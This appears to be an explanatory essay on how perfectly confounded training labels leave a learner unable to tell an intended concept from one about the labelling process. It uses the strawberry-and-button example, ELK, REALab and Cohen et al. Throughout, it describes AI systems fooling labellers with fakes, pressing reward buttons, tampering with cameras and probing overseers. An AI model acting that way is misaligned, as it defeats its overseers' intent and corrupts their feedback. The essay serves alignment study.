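# Why perfectly confounded training labels make an intended concept unidentifiable

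## The set-up: an intended concept, a labelling process and a button

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program works out a rule from labelled examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a description of a mushroom, with a label, such as "edible" or "poisonous". The program, or learner, searches a set of candidate rules for one that gives the right labels, then applies it to unlabelled inputs. The examples come from a training distribution, in which some inputs appear often, some rarely and some never. Engineers usually hold back some examples from this distribution and test the finished rule on them. Good performance on these held-out data shows that the learner has done more than memorise its training examples.

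The designer has a concept in mind, such as mushrooms that are safe to eat, but the learner is given an expert's label for each mushroom. The labels usually match the concept. When a rule about what the expert writes fits the examples exactly as well as a rule about which mushrooms are safe, the examples give no reason to pick one over the other.

### A strawberry on a pedestal

*Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives a concrete example of this problem. The designers of a general-purpose AI system want it to put a strawberry on the pedestal in front of its webcam. To teach it what counts as a strawberry, they show it strawberries and other objects, both on and off the pedestal. One person, User1, chooses the objects and places them in front of the webcam. Another person, User2, watches and presses a button when there is what looks like a strawberry on the pedestal.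 Pressing the button labels the example as positive. After training, the system can make its own objects and put them in the room, possibly with User2 still at the button.

Yudkowsky uses two people to separate two causal roles. User1 determines which situations appear in training, and User2 determines the label each one gets.

Suppose the system makes a plastic strawberry good enough to fool User2, or builds a small robot that presses the button. The designers wanted neither, but both produce a positive label, and a system that tried either plan to see whether it counted would find that it did. Adding a User3 who watches for fakes and holds an override button makes the trick harder, but the problem remains because the system could model User3 too, and then fool or bypass that person.

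### Where a label comes from

Each press of the button results from a chain of causes. A farm grows a strawberry, User1 carries it to the pedestal, it sits there, User2 sees it and judges it to be a strawberry, and User2's hand moves to the button. The designers want to point at the strawberry, and the finger they point with is User2's judgement and hand, which explains the title of Yudkowsky's page.

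The intended concept is the rule the designer wants the learner to learn, which here is "there is a strawberry on the pedestal". The labelling process is the whole chain of causes that produces the recorded label, including the labeller's perception, judgement and button press. The process concept is a rule about that chain that the learner might learn, namely "whatever makes the labelling process output a positive label".

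Statisticians who study surveys have long separated what they want to measure from the answer they record. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, carry this habit over to the labelling of training data. In their basic model, the label that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ is

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the true label, $\beta_j$ is error that comes from the difficulty of the item, $\rho_i$ is error that comes from lasting tendencies of the annotator, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is error from passing circumstances such as fatigue. An annotator without medical training who twice marks a true claim about vitamin D as false shows a lasting tendency. One who gets a fact about Venus right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday has merely slipped. The difference matters to a learner, because a mistake that recurs under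 conditions the learner could detect is itself a pattern to learn. A labeller who always accepts plastic strawberries makes such a mistake, a regular labeller error, and mistakes of this sort tilt the evidence towards the process concept. The case at issue first is the cleaner one in which the error is zero on every training example.

A labelling process need not involve a person. Developers now train coding agents, which are AI systems that repair software, by running hidden tests on each proposed repair. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) describes a set-up in which a repair earns a reward of 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise, and the agent sees the written description of the fault but never the tests. The intended concept is "this repair does what the description asks", and the process concept is "this repair passes the hidden tests". A repair can satisfy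 either concept without satisfying the other. A test may reject a correct repair because it demands the exact wording of an error message that the description never mentioned, or a wrong repair may pass because no test covers what it breaks.

### Several concepts, one set of labels

Yudkowsky names several concepts that could separate the positive examples from the negative ones in the strawberry case:

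- strawberries;
- objects that come from strawberry farms;
- objects that lead User2 to think that something is a strawberry;
- any chain of events that ends with a press of the button.

These concepts refer to different points in a causal chain. The farm comes before the strawberry, and the judgement and the press come after it. If User1 brings only farm-grown strawberries and objects that nobody would mistake for a strawberry, and User2 never errs, all of the concepts apply to the same training examples. A strawberry grown on a windowsill would separate the farm concept from the rest, but User1 never brings one.

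The ambiguity can also arise without any rule about the labeller. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* retells an old fable about a neural network that learned to detect tanks hidden in a forest. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days, so "tank", "sunny day" and "bright picture" fitted the labels equally well. The events probably never happened, according to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, but the fable still works as a thought experiment. Somebody who noticed the problem could rule out the weather by photographing a tank under cloud and labelling the picture "tank". The strawberry case is different because the label for a convincing plastic strawberry has to come from User2, who presses the button.

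### Perfect confounding

Two concepts are perfectly confounded when they give the same label to every example the training distribution can produce. For the intended concept and the process concept, this means $c(x) = p(x)$ for every such example $x$, where $c(x)$ is the label the intended concept gives to the situation $x$ and $p(x)$ is the label the process concept gives, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. A distinguishing example is an $x$ for which $c(x) \neq p(x)$. The table has one, in its last row.

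| Situation | Strawberry on the pedestal? | Button pressed? | Can occur in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe strawberry on the pedestal | yes | yes | yes |
| Small, pale strawberry on the pedestal | yes | yes | yes |
| Lemon on the pedestal | no | no | yes |
| Strawberry on the floor, pedestal empty | no | no | yes |
| Convincing plastic strawberry on the pedestal | no | yes | never |

The word "can" in the definition covers even very rare examples. If User1 brought a convincing fake once in a million examples, the concepts would no longer be perfectly confounded, although a learner with a thousand examples would probably never see one. Confounding depends on the distribution as well as the concepts, so the same pair may be confounded for one User1 and easy to separate for another with different shopping habits. Held-out data come from the same distribution as the training data, so perfectly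 confounded concepts get the same score on them too.

The rows of the table are situations rather than pictures. If the fake and the fruit produced identical pixels and the learner had no other information, no rule it could learn would tell them apart. Yudkowsky wants the learned concept to be about the causes of the image for a related reason. A system with a goal about images could achieve it by putting a monitor in front of its own webcam. The example therefore assumes that the learner has enough information about the room to tell the last row from the first, as a system that moulded the plastic itself would.

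A small count shows how much room the labels leave. Describe each situation by just two yes-or-no facts: whether there is a strawberry on the pedestal, and whether the button gets pressed. There are four combinations of these facts, and a rule has to label each one positive or negative, which makes $2^4 = 16$ possible rules. Training contains only the combinations yes-yes (labelled positive) and no-no (labelled negative). Twelve rules get at least one of those wrong. The remaining four make up the version space, the set of candidate rules that fit every training example:

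- positive if there is a strawberry;
- positive if the button gets pressed;
- positive only if both hold;
- positive if either holds.

With more facts about the room the version space grows quickly, and the intended concept is one member among many.

Designers can cause perfect confounding by trying to keep their labels accurate. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which lists Yudkowsky's page among the most relevant earlier statements of its problem, describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People judge the system's plans by looking at the camera footage each plan is expected to produce. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage still looks fine. An obvious remedy is to train the system to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using only situations simple enough for people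 to be sure of the answer. But in those situations "the diamond is there" and "a person who saw the footage would conclude that the diamond is there" always agree, because every example that would distinguish them is a doubtful case that the designers excluded.

### Identifiability and inductive bias

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Suppose a clerk repeatedly weighs two parcels together but never separately. The clerk will learn their combined weight very precisely, but the weight of either parcel alone is unidentifiable, because parcels of one and three kilograms give the same readings as two parcels of two kilograms. Similarly, a concept is unidentifiable when some rival concept fits the data equally well, however much data there is. Part of the answer may still be identifiable, as the combined weight is. In the strawberry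 case, for example, the labels do determine what to call a lemon.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, make a claim of this kind about an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes. If people send it a large reward to show that something in the world satisfies them, it may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that". This claim is only about what evidence can exclude. How strongly a particular agent leans towards that conclusion before seeing the evidence depends on how the agent is built.

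That lean is called inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner return one rule rather than another when both fit the data equally well. Take a simple learner that goes through a list of facts in order and stops at the first one that separates the positive examples from the negative. It returns the intended concept if "strawberry on the pedestal" comes first on its list, and the process concept if "button pressed" does. Neither version makes any mistakes on the training data or held-out data, but they disagree when shown a plastic strawberry. Nobody writes such a list for a neural network. The network's bias comes from things like its architecture, its training procedure and what it learned earlier, and engineers often discover the bias only by experiment. Machine-learning researchers call a more general form of this problem underspecification.

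### A toy environment

Yudkowsky's page ends with a one-paragraph proposal for such an experiment, without code or results. The toy model would include a simulated User2 that sometimes makes regular mistakes, and the learner would have actions that press the labelling button directly. The test phase could add new regularities in the simulated labeller or new ways to manipulate the button. These additions would represent a system becoming more capable after training. The experiment would test whether an algorithm can be made to learn the compact properties of the strawberry without learning the concepts further down the chain.

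If a simulated labeller accepts plastic strawberries during training, the data includes examples that distinguish the two concepts, so they are no longer perfectly confounded. The labels on those examples agree with the process concept. If a way to reach the button first appears at test time, the training data stays perfectly confounded and the distinguishing example is in the test. The two versions test different things about the learner, though their code might differ by a few lines.

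DeepMind's *REALab* platform (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) has some of the same parts. Its agents should collect apples in simulated rooms. In most such simulations, the agent cannot interfere with the channel that delivers its reward. REALab stores the reward in the room, for instance as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry off. The experimenters record the true score separately and use it only for evaluation. An agent trained on the stored reward went straight to the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples. Another agent was trained to imitate a demonstrator, whose actions it received through a similar object. It gathered apples and left the object alone.

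In the first result, the agent's training data included examples that distinguished the process concept from the intended one. The agent could move the blocks during training, and Kumar and colleagues note that the readings it got from doing so were much larger than the reward from apples. Because these examples favoured moving the blocks, the result does not show that a learner would choose the process concept without such evidence.

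Under perfect confounding, the training data can't help the learner choose between the intended concept and the process concept, because the two agree on every situation that training can produce. The plastic strawberry, where they differ, appears only after training, if at all. Could more of the same examples ever determine which concept the learner should return? If not, what does an experimenter learn by training a learner on such data and then showing it the plastic strawberry?

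## The proof that more of the same data cannot help

No number of perfectly confounded examples can determine which concept the learner should return. There are three ways to prove this. The first tracks which rules remain consistent with the data, the second tracks how probable each rule is, and the third counts the mistakes that the ambiguity can cause.

### Neither rule ever drops out

Suppose the intended concept $c$ and the process concept $p$ are perfectly confounded, and imagine two worlds. In one, the designers want strawberries, and the correct label for each situation $x$ is $c(x)$. In the other, they run a button factory and really do want a detector of button presses, so the correct label is $p(x)$. If the same $n$ situations come up in both worlds, the two training sets are

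$$(x_1, c(x_1)), \dots, (x_n, c(x_n)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (x_1, p(x_1)), \dots, (x_n, p(x_n)).$$

Since $c(x_i) = p(x_i)$ for every $i$, labeling the examples with $c$ gives the same training set as labeling them with $p$. A rule leaves the version space only when it mislabels a training example. Neither $c$ nor $p$ ever does, so both remain no matter how many such examples are added.

The argument also covers learners that don't keep a version space, such as neural networks and decision trees. A deterministic learning program that gets the same training set in both worlds must return the same predictor in both. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this observation repeatedly in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, in their proofs about learning from one region of inputs and predicting in another. A program that uses random numbers is as likely to return any given predictor in one world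 as in the other.

Yang and colleagues argue that giving the learner very few rules to choose from isn't enough to avoid the problem. Among any three different yes-or-no rules over an infinite set of inputs, at least two must agree on infinitely many inputs. If the first rule agrees with the second on only finitely many inputs, and with the third on only finitely many, then the second and third both give the opposite answer to the first on the infinitely many inputs that remain, so they agree with each other there. Training only on inputs where two rules agree will never separate them.

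*The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (Mitchell, 1980) draws a broader conclusion from the same kind of reasoning. A learner with no preference among rules starts with every possible rule, discards those that the examples contradict, and classifies each new input by a majority vote of the rules that remain. In the strawberry example, four of the sixteen rules survive training. For a plastic strawberry that gets the button pressed, "strawberry" and "both" predict negative while "button" and "either" predict positive, so the vote is tied. The vote is also tied for a real strawberry when the button is jammed.

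Such a learner cannot avoid ties like these. Every surviving rule has a counterpart that differs from it only on the new input, so the votes always cancel. The learner can therefore label only the inputs it has already had in training. To label any others it needs a bias, which Mitchell defined, in a passage that Gordon and desJardins quote, as any basis for choosing between generalisations "other than strict consistency with the instances". An unbiased learner can ordinarily get the label for a new input if that input later appears in training, but under perfect confounding the training distribution never produces a plastic strawberry, so more data from it will never supply that label.

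### The odds stay where they started

A learner can also hold the rules with different degrees of confidence and revise these as examples arrive. Bayes' theorem gives the revision. In the odds form that Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, set out for comparing two models, it is

$$\frac{P(c \mid \text{data})}{P(p \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(c)}{P(p)} \times \frac{P(\text{data} \mid c)}{P(\text{data} \mid p)}.$$

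The left-hand side is the posterior odds, the learner's relative confidence in the two concepts after seeing the data. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, the learner's relative confidence before seeing the data. The second is the Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under each concept.

If the labels contain no errors, every training label has a probability of 1 under both concepts. The chance that User1 picks a particular object is also the same under both, so it cancels when the two are compared. Each example therefore multiplies the odds between the concepts by 1, and no number of examples can change them. A learner that starts at 9:1 in favour of the strawberry concept is still at 9:1 after ten million examples.

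More of the same data can still rule out other concepts. Suppose the learner starts with 45% on "strawberry", 5% on "button pressed" and 50% on "any fruit on the pedestal". User1 then puts a lemon on the pedestal and User2 doesn't press the button, which rules out the fruit rule. The learner now has 90% on "strawberry" and 10% on "button pressed". Both probabilities have doubled, so the odds between the intended concept and the unwanted one are still 9:1.

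Sosa and colleagues describe the same pattern in general terms. They divide the unknowns into a part that affects the probability of the data and a part that doesn't. Once the first part is fixed, the data provide no further information about the second, although the second part's overall probabilities can still shift while the data are narrowing down the first. In the strawberry case, the first part is how to label the situations that training can produce, and the second is how to label everything else.

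Sometimes the odds move for a while before they settle. *The relative value of interventional and observational samples* (Lungu, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that must decide whether A causes B or B causes A, in a simple model where both quantities follow bell curves. For every strength of the effect in one direction, there is a strength in the other direction that makes the data exactly as probable. As data accumulate, the learner finds out how strongly A and B are linked, and that strength may have had different prior probabilities under the two causal hypotheses. The odds then settle at a value that depends on those priors and need not be even.

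If a learner ends up at 70% for "A causes B", that result isn't a test of the causal direction. Lungu and colleagues explain that the result can be above or below one half whichever direction is true, and that a person would already need to know the true strengths to choose the threshold. Similarly, if a learner's confidence in the strawberry concept is 90% after a million examples, it may have been 90% before the first one.

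### A floor under the error

How much can the ambiguity cost once the system is in use? Let $d$ be the share of deployment cases on which the two concepts disagree, and let $h$ be any predictor that gives yes-or-no labels. Where $c$ and $p$ disagree, $h$ has to match one of them and miss the other, so it makes exactly one error between the two. Where they agree, $h$ is either right under both or wrong under both. Writing $a$ for the share of cases where the concepts agree and $h$ is wrong, we get

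$$\mathrm{err}_c(h) + \mathrm{err}_p(h) = d + 2a \ge d.$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_c(h)$ is the predictor's error rate if the designers meant $c$, and $\mathrm{err}_p(h)$ is its error rate if they meant $p$. If two numbers add up to at least $d$, the larger one is at least $d/2$. The learner had the same training data in both worlds, so it couldn't have prepared one predictor for the first and a different one for the second. If the concepts disagree on 40% of deployment cases, every learner errs on at least 20% of cases in one of the two worlds. (For a learner that uses random numbers, the same holds for its average error.)

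An example with 1,000 deployment cases shows how this error is distributed for different predictors. In 300 cases, there is a convincing plastic strawberry and User2 presses the button. In another 100, there is a real strawberry but the button is jammed. The concepts agree on the other 600, and every predictor in the table gets those right.

| Predictor | Error if the designers meant "strawberry" | Error if the designers meant "button pressed" |
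|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 0% | 40% |
| Button pressed | 40% | 0% |
| Positive only if both hold | 10% | 30% |
| Positive if either holds | 30% | 10% |
| Toss a coin when the two differ | 20% on average | 20% on average |

Every row adds up to 40%. The cautious rule in the third row never accepts a plastic strawberry, but it also rejects real fruit whenever the button is jammed. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound of the same form for causal models.

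A similar result holds if the learner only has to name the right concept, without labeling anything. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves it for learners that infer people's preferences from their choices between pairs of options, where two different models can assign the same probabilities to those choices. Let $t$ be the probability that a test picks the first model. Because the data have the same distribution under both models, $t$ is the same whichever one is true. The test errs with probability $1 - t$ if the first model is true and $t$ if the second is. These add up to 1, so one of them is at least a half. The paper proves this bound for every sample size, including for randomized tests.

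### Why the usual remedies fail

Random guessing, shown in the last row of the table, reaches the floor, so no strategy can do better in the worst case.

Regularisation is one way to give a learner an inductive bias. It adds a penalty during training that steers the learner towards some rules, usually simple ones, and away from others. If the penalty counts how many sensor readings a rule uses, the learner returns the process concept, because "button pressed" needs one reading and "strawberry" needs thousands of pixels. If the penalty instead applies to any rule that uses something other than the camera, the learner returns "strawberry". Each penalty breaks the tie the same way in both worlds, because the engineer chose it before the data arrived. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues more generally that theory can justify a learning method relative to the class of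 rules its user chose, but offers no absolute justification for choosing that class.

A larger model can represent more rules, which can only add to the version space, because every rule that fitted the data before still fits. Training the larger model might happen to produce the intended concept where training the smaller one didn't, but this would be due to a change in bias, since the evidence is the same.

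Held-out validation can't distinguish perfectly confounded concepts either, because they always get the same score on held-out data. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, gives the same tie in every round. This is consistent with the standard guarantees of learning theory, which concern new examples from the same distribution, where both concepts predict every label correctly.

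Yang and colleagues prove two results about when a more varied training set helps. If the learner has finitely many rules to choose from and every possible input has some chance of appearing in training, then one sample size is enough to make the error small with high probability, whichever rule is correct. But if training leaves out some inputs, this guarantee can fail, even when training includes infinitely many others. For any class of at least three rules and any test distribution that covers all inputs, they construct a training distribution on which every learner can fail. At every sample size, there is a correct rule for which the learner's error stays above a fixed amount at least half the time. For example, if a training set contains only real strawberries, adding more varieties of them is no substitute for adding a plastic one.

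### But networks often do learn what their designers meant

An engineer could fairly object that if the data can't pick out the intended concept, training should fail more often than it does. Neural networks generalise well to photographs they weren't trained on, even though their designers rarely think about rival concepts.

Ordinary training data are often not perfectly confounded. A large collection of photographs may contain tanks under cloud and empty forests in sunshine without anyone planning it.

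A learner can return the right rule even though the data haven't ruled out the alternatives. Yang and colleagues give an example in which the inputs are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. One candidate rule labels every number negative, and each of the others labels a single number positive and the rest negative. The learner goes through a list of these rules, starting with "always negative", and returns the first one that fits its examples. If "always negative" is correct, the learner returns it at once and never changes its answer. Yet after the learner has seen the labels of the first million numbers, "positive only at 1,000,001" fits them just as well, and so do infinitely many other rules.

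The learner succeeded because of the order of its list. If the correct rule had been "positive only at 1,000,001", the same learner would have been wrong for the first million numbers. Trained networks are in the same position whenever their data are perfectly confounded. A network that returns the strawberry concept would fail in the button factory, where the training data are identical but the intended concept is different. When networks generalise as intended from such data, it is evidence that their biases suit the tasks people set them. This evidence has to come from experiments, because the proof does not establish which concepts networks return.

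The floor is also a worst case, which an engineer may have good reason to think is unlikely. Suppose that, of all the projects that produce data like these, nine in ten are meant to teach the strawberry concept and one in ten the button concept. A learner that always returns the strawberry concept is wrong on 40% of cases in a tenth of the projects, for an average error of 4%. The proof implies that the 9:1 ratio has to come from somewhere other than the labelled examples. It does not imply that a learner will choose the wrong concept, or that it is equally likely to choose either one.

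The proof needs two more assumptions. First, both concepts must be available to the learner. If its rules can't depend on the button or on User2 in any way, "button pressed" is ruled out before any data arrive, though other alternatives, such as "grown on a strawberry farm", might remain. Second, the labels must be the only evidence. A written instruction would be further evidence. So would User1's choice of objects, if User1 would have brought different things to the pedestal when training a press detector. In that case, the Bayes factor is no longer 1.

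### How this differs from the no-free-lunch theorems

The confounding result is related to the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results that appear to show that no learning algorithm is better than any other. But it needs much weaker assumptions than they do.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the theorems with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. A learner finds out whether six of them are tasty and has to predict the other two, which could turn out in four ways. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one of the four cases, one right in two, and neither right in the last. Every learner's error, averaged over the four cases, is therefore one half.

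The original result comes from *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996). On this kind of average, cross-validation does no better than "anti-cross-validation", which picks the method with the worst validation score. Wolpert also concluded that low training error, a large sample and a class of rules with little flexibility don't together guarantee low error on inputs outside the training set.

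The weak point is the average, which counts every possible labelling of the unseen bowls equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this amounts to assuming a world in which learning is impossible, and they see no reason to accept that assumption. They keep a more modest claim, that any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. They connect this with Mitchell's point that every such algorithm needs an inductive bias.

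The confounding result doesn't average over possible worlds. It needs only two rules, and both can be sensible. Knowledge that shrinks the set of candidates often defeats a no-free-lunch argument. If tastiness depended only on temperature, for example, any six bowls would settle the other two. But a strawberry learner that has narrowed its candidates to "strawberry" and "button pressed" still can't tell which one is intended. More data would also solve the oatmeal problem, because after eight different bowls there is nothing left to predict, but the strawberry learner never sees the plastic strawberry, however long training continues. Yang and colleagues make a similar distinction. They write that classical no-free-lunch theorems are usually warnings about allowing too many candidate rules, whereas their own result comes from how the inputs are divided between training and testing.

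### When distinguishing examples are rare

Everything changes, at least in principle, if training can produce a distinguishing example at all. Take "strawberry" and "object from a strawberry farm", which a strawberry grown on a windowsill would separate. Suppose User1 brings one at a rate of $e$ per example. The chance that a single example isn't a windowsill strawberry is $1 - e$, so the chance of getting none in $n$ independent draws is $(1-e)^n$. For a 95% chance of at least one, this has to be no more than 0.05, which gives

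$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-e)} \approx \frac{3}{e}.$$

| Rate of distinguishing examples | Examples needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 0 | no number is enough |

Without labelling errors, one windowsill strawberry with a positive label rules out the farm rule. The rule gave that label a probability of zero, so its posterior probability is zero however strongly the learner favoured it before. But when $e = 0$, $(1-e)^n$ is 1 for every $n$, so no such strawberry ever appears in the data. Designers who can't tell whether $e$ is one in a million or exactly zero don't know whether they need much more data or whether no amount would be enough.

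Now suppose that each recorded label has a probability $q$ of being flipped by accident, independently of the situation and of the other labels. Because the concepts are perfectly confounded, if $m$ of the $n$ labels match one concept, the same $m$ match the other. The data therefore has a probability proportional to $(1-q)^m q^{n-m}$ under either concept, and the odds stay at 9:1.

Under near-confounding, flipped labels make each distinguishing example less informative. A windowsill strawberry with a positive label multiplies the odds of "strawberry" by $(1-q)/q$, which is 9 if one label in ten is wrong. A learner that started at 9:1 in favour of the farm rule would reach even odds after one such example and 9:1 in favour of "strawberry" after two. But a mistaken negative label would shift the odds just as far the other way. So the learner needs several distinguishing examples, and more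 draws to get them. The next table gives the number it needs for most of their labels to be right at least about 95% of the time, when $e$ is one in a thousand.

| Labels flipped | Distinguishing examples needed | Draws for a 95% chance of that many |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 2,995 |
| 10% | 3 | about 6,300 |
| 30% | 15 | about 21,900 |
| 50% | no number is enough | no number is enough |

These figures are for a learner that makes full use of every example. Real training can be much worse. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained simulated mice to find cheese in mazes. In most of the training mazes the cheese was in the top left corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" led to the same behaviour. The experimenters varied the share of mazes with the cheese somewhere else, then tested the mice only on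 mazes that separated the two goals. With a standard training method, the mice kept heading for the corner until about 10% of the training mazes separated the goals. In another maze, where the rival goal was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough. The paper also cites an earlier experiment with the game CoinRun, in which 2% was enough.

At a rate of 1%, about ten in every thousand mazes are separating mazes, so the mice must have trained on some. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain how training can still go wrong. If the reward for each maze runs from 0 to 1, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 1 point in each separating maze and nothing in the others. When separating mazes make up 1% of training, its average score is therefore within 0.01 of the best possible. Training never finds exactly the best behaviour, and if it stops anywhere within 0.01 of the best score,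 it can produce the corner-seeking mouse.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assumed that the reward in the separating mazes was reliable, so each of these mazes pushed the mouse towards the cheese. The strawberry designers cannot assume this. The windowsill strawberry does help in the same way, because User2 recognises it and presses the button, but User2 also presses the button for a convincing plastic strawberry. More examples would average out accidental label flips, but they only reinforce a regular error like this one. The more plastic strawberries User1 brings, the more confident the learner becomes that it was meant to get the button pressed.

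## What changes when the labeller makes mistakes

User2's mistakes can only count against the intended concept. Each training label is whatever the labelling process produced, so a rule that correctly describes the whole process fits every example, including the mistakes. The intended concept, "strawberry on the pedestal", fits only the examples that User2 labelled correctly. If User2 makes no mistakes, it fits the data as well as the process concept does, and no set of labels could make it fit better.

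If the designers give User2 a knife to cut objects open before deciding, User2 recognises that the strawberry is plastic and does not press the button. "Strawberry" predicts this negative label, and so does the process concept, because the process now includes the knife. The example used to count against the intended concept, but now it fits both concepts equally well. Perfectly correct labels therefore leave the two concepts perfectly confounded, because better labelling removes evidence against the intended concept but adds none for it.

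Corrected labels can rule out narrower rules about the labeller. If another user, User3, reviews the recordings and corrects the label on a plastic strawberry, the corrected label contradicts "whatever makes User2 press the button". It agrees with "whatever the record shows after User3's review", so some process concept always fits the labels, though it may take longer to describe.

Yudkowsky traces the asymmetry to the order of causes. Strawberries cause presses, so a rule about presses already takes strawberries into account, but a rule about strawberries can't account for anything later in the causal chain. If User2 slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry, nothing about strawberries, farms or even User2's beliefs explains that label. To predict labels as accurately as possible, a learner would have to learn that positive labels are more likely when there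 is a banana peel on the control room floor.

### What a hundred plastic strawberries cost

A learner doesn't have to take every label at face value. It could keep the strawberry rule and write off the exceptions as noise. The principle of minimum description length, a standard way to trade a rule's simplicity against its fit, puts a price on doing so. It prefers the rule with the smallest total

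$$L(\text{rule}) + L(\text{labels} \mid \text{rule}),$$

where the first term is the number of bits needed to write down the rule and the second is the number needed to write down the labels for someone who already has the rule and the situations.

Say User2 labels 10,000 cases, accepts 100 plastic strawberries among them and makes no other mistakes. If the learner treats the exceptions as noise that hits 1% of labels at random, each label costs the entropy of a 1% event:

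$$H(0.01) = 0.01 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.01} + 0.99 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.99} \approx 0.0808 \text{ bits}.$$

If the strawberry rule is used to describe 10,000 labels, correcting it for the 100 mistakes takes about 808 bits. A rule that models User2 well enough to predict all 100 mistakes needs no corrections, so it gives the shorter total description if modelling User2 takes fewer than 808 bits more than describing strawberries does.

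That is roughly the information in a hundred characters of plain text, which isn't much for a model of somebody's eyesight and judgement. At 10,000 labels the strawberry rule could easily still need fewer bits in total, even with its corrections. But the corrections take more bits as the data grows, while the model of User2 stays the same size. The table assumes the model of User2 takes 50,000 bits more than the strawberry rule.

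| Share of labels that are regular errors | Cost of treating them as noise, per 10,000 labels | Labels needed to outweigh 50,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 808 bits | about 619,000 |
| 0.1% | 114 bits | about 4.4 million |
| 0.01% | 15 bits | about 34 million |
| none | 0 bits | no number is enough |

Raising the penalty on complicated rules from 50,000 bits to 50 million would only move the crossover to a larger dataset. With enough data, a regular labelling error outweighs any fixed preference for simplicity. The preference persists only in the last row, where the labels are perfect.

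The learner also has simpler options than modelling the whole of User2. "A strawberry or a convincing plastic strawberry" fits all 10,000 labels and might take only a few dozen more bits to describe than "a strawberry". A learner biased toward short descriptions would pick this patched rule long before it modelled User2's eyesight. The patched rule accepts fakes but still rejects the robot that presses the button, so it is a smaller failure than the process concept. If User2 also mistakes wax strawberries, painted pebbles and good photographs for strawberries, the learner needs a patch for each, and eventually the list of patches becomes longer than a model of what fools User2.

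### Slips that nobody could predict

Suppose instead that the same 100 mistakes are slips of the finger, scattered at random. Correcting the strawberry rule still takes 808 bits, but so does correcting a model of User2, because nothing the learner can detect shows which presses were slips. The process concept therefore gains no advantage, for the same reason that random flips did not change the odds under perfect confounding.

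Many real mistakes fall in between. If User2 accepts half of 200 plastic strawberries in no particular pattern, a good model of User2 still needs one bit per strawberry to record which ones. The process concept therefore needs 200 bits for these labels, 608 fewer than the 808 the competing concept needs.

Whether a mistake is predictable depends on the learner as well as the labeller. The press caused by the banana peel is noise to a system that sees only the pedestal, but a system with a camera in the control room could learn to predict it. A more capable learner could therefore find evidence for the process concept in labels that were harmless to a weaker one. Yudkowsky warns of this happening when a system understands only strawberries during development and later comes to understand User2's psychology.

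*SIMIT* (2026), which describes a way for vision-language models to improve themselves, notes that label noise unrelated to the input leaves the best rule unchanged even at substantial rates, whereas noise concentrated on a model's existing mistakes reinforces them. It therefore measures how much more often the labels are wrong on questions the model already gets wrong than on questions it gets right. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites the benchmark NoiseBench, on which errors made by experts, crowd workers and language models were considerably harder to cope with than simulated noise. This is what one would expect if real errors have patterns.

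### Why testing a fake on User2 doesn't help

A learner that can act might try to settle the question by showing User2 a plastic strawberry, but User2 will press the button if the fake is convincing. Suppose the learner starts at 9:1 in favour of the strawberry concept and allows for a 1% chance of a random slip. A press has a probability of 1% under the strawberry concept and 99% under the process concept, so this one trial moves the odds to 11:1 in favour of the process concept. If User2 rejects the fake, the odds don't change, because that result is equally likely under both concepts.

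This experiment is a valid test of what produces labels, but it can't show what the designers meant because, as Yudkowsky points out, it interferes with the channel that was supposed to carry that information. Describing the fake to the designers and asking whether it would count is a different experiment, because they would then know it is plastic.

Cohen and colleagues build an argument about advanced agents on an experiment of this kind. Their agent, which learns its goal from its rewards, has two hypotheses: the goal is either the state of the world that the reward reports, or the physical signal itself, such as a number in a memory cell. Cohen restates the argument's six assumptions in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay written for a prize competition:

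- an advanced agent comes up with hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does;
- it understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding;
- it has no large inductive bias against the signal hypothesis;
- an experiment that separates the two hypotheses is cheap according to both of them;
- if nobody could find a theoretical argument that rules out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it;
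- an advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

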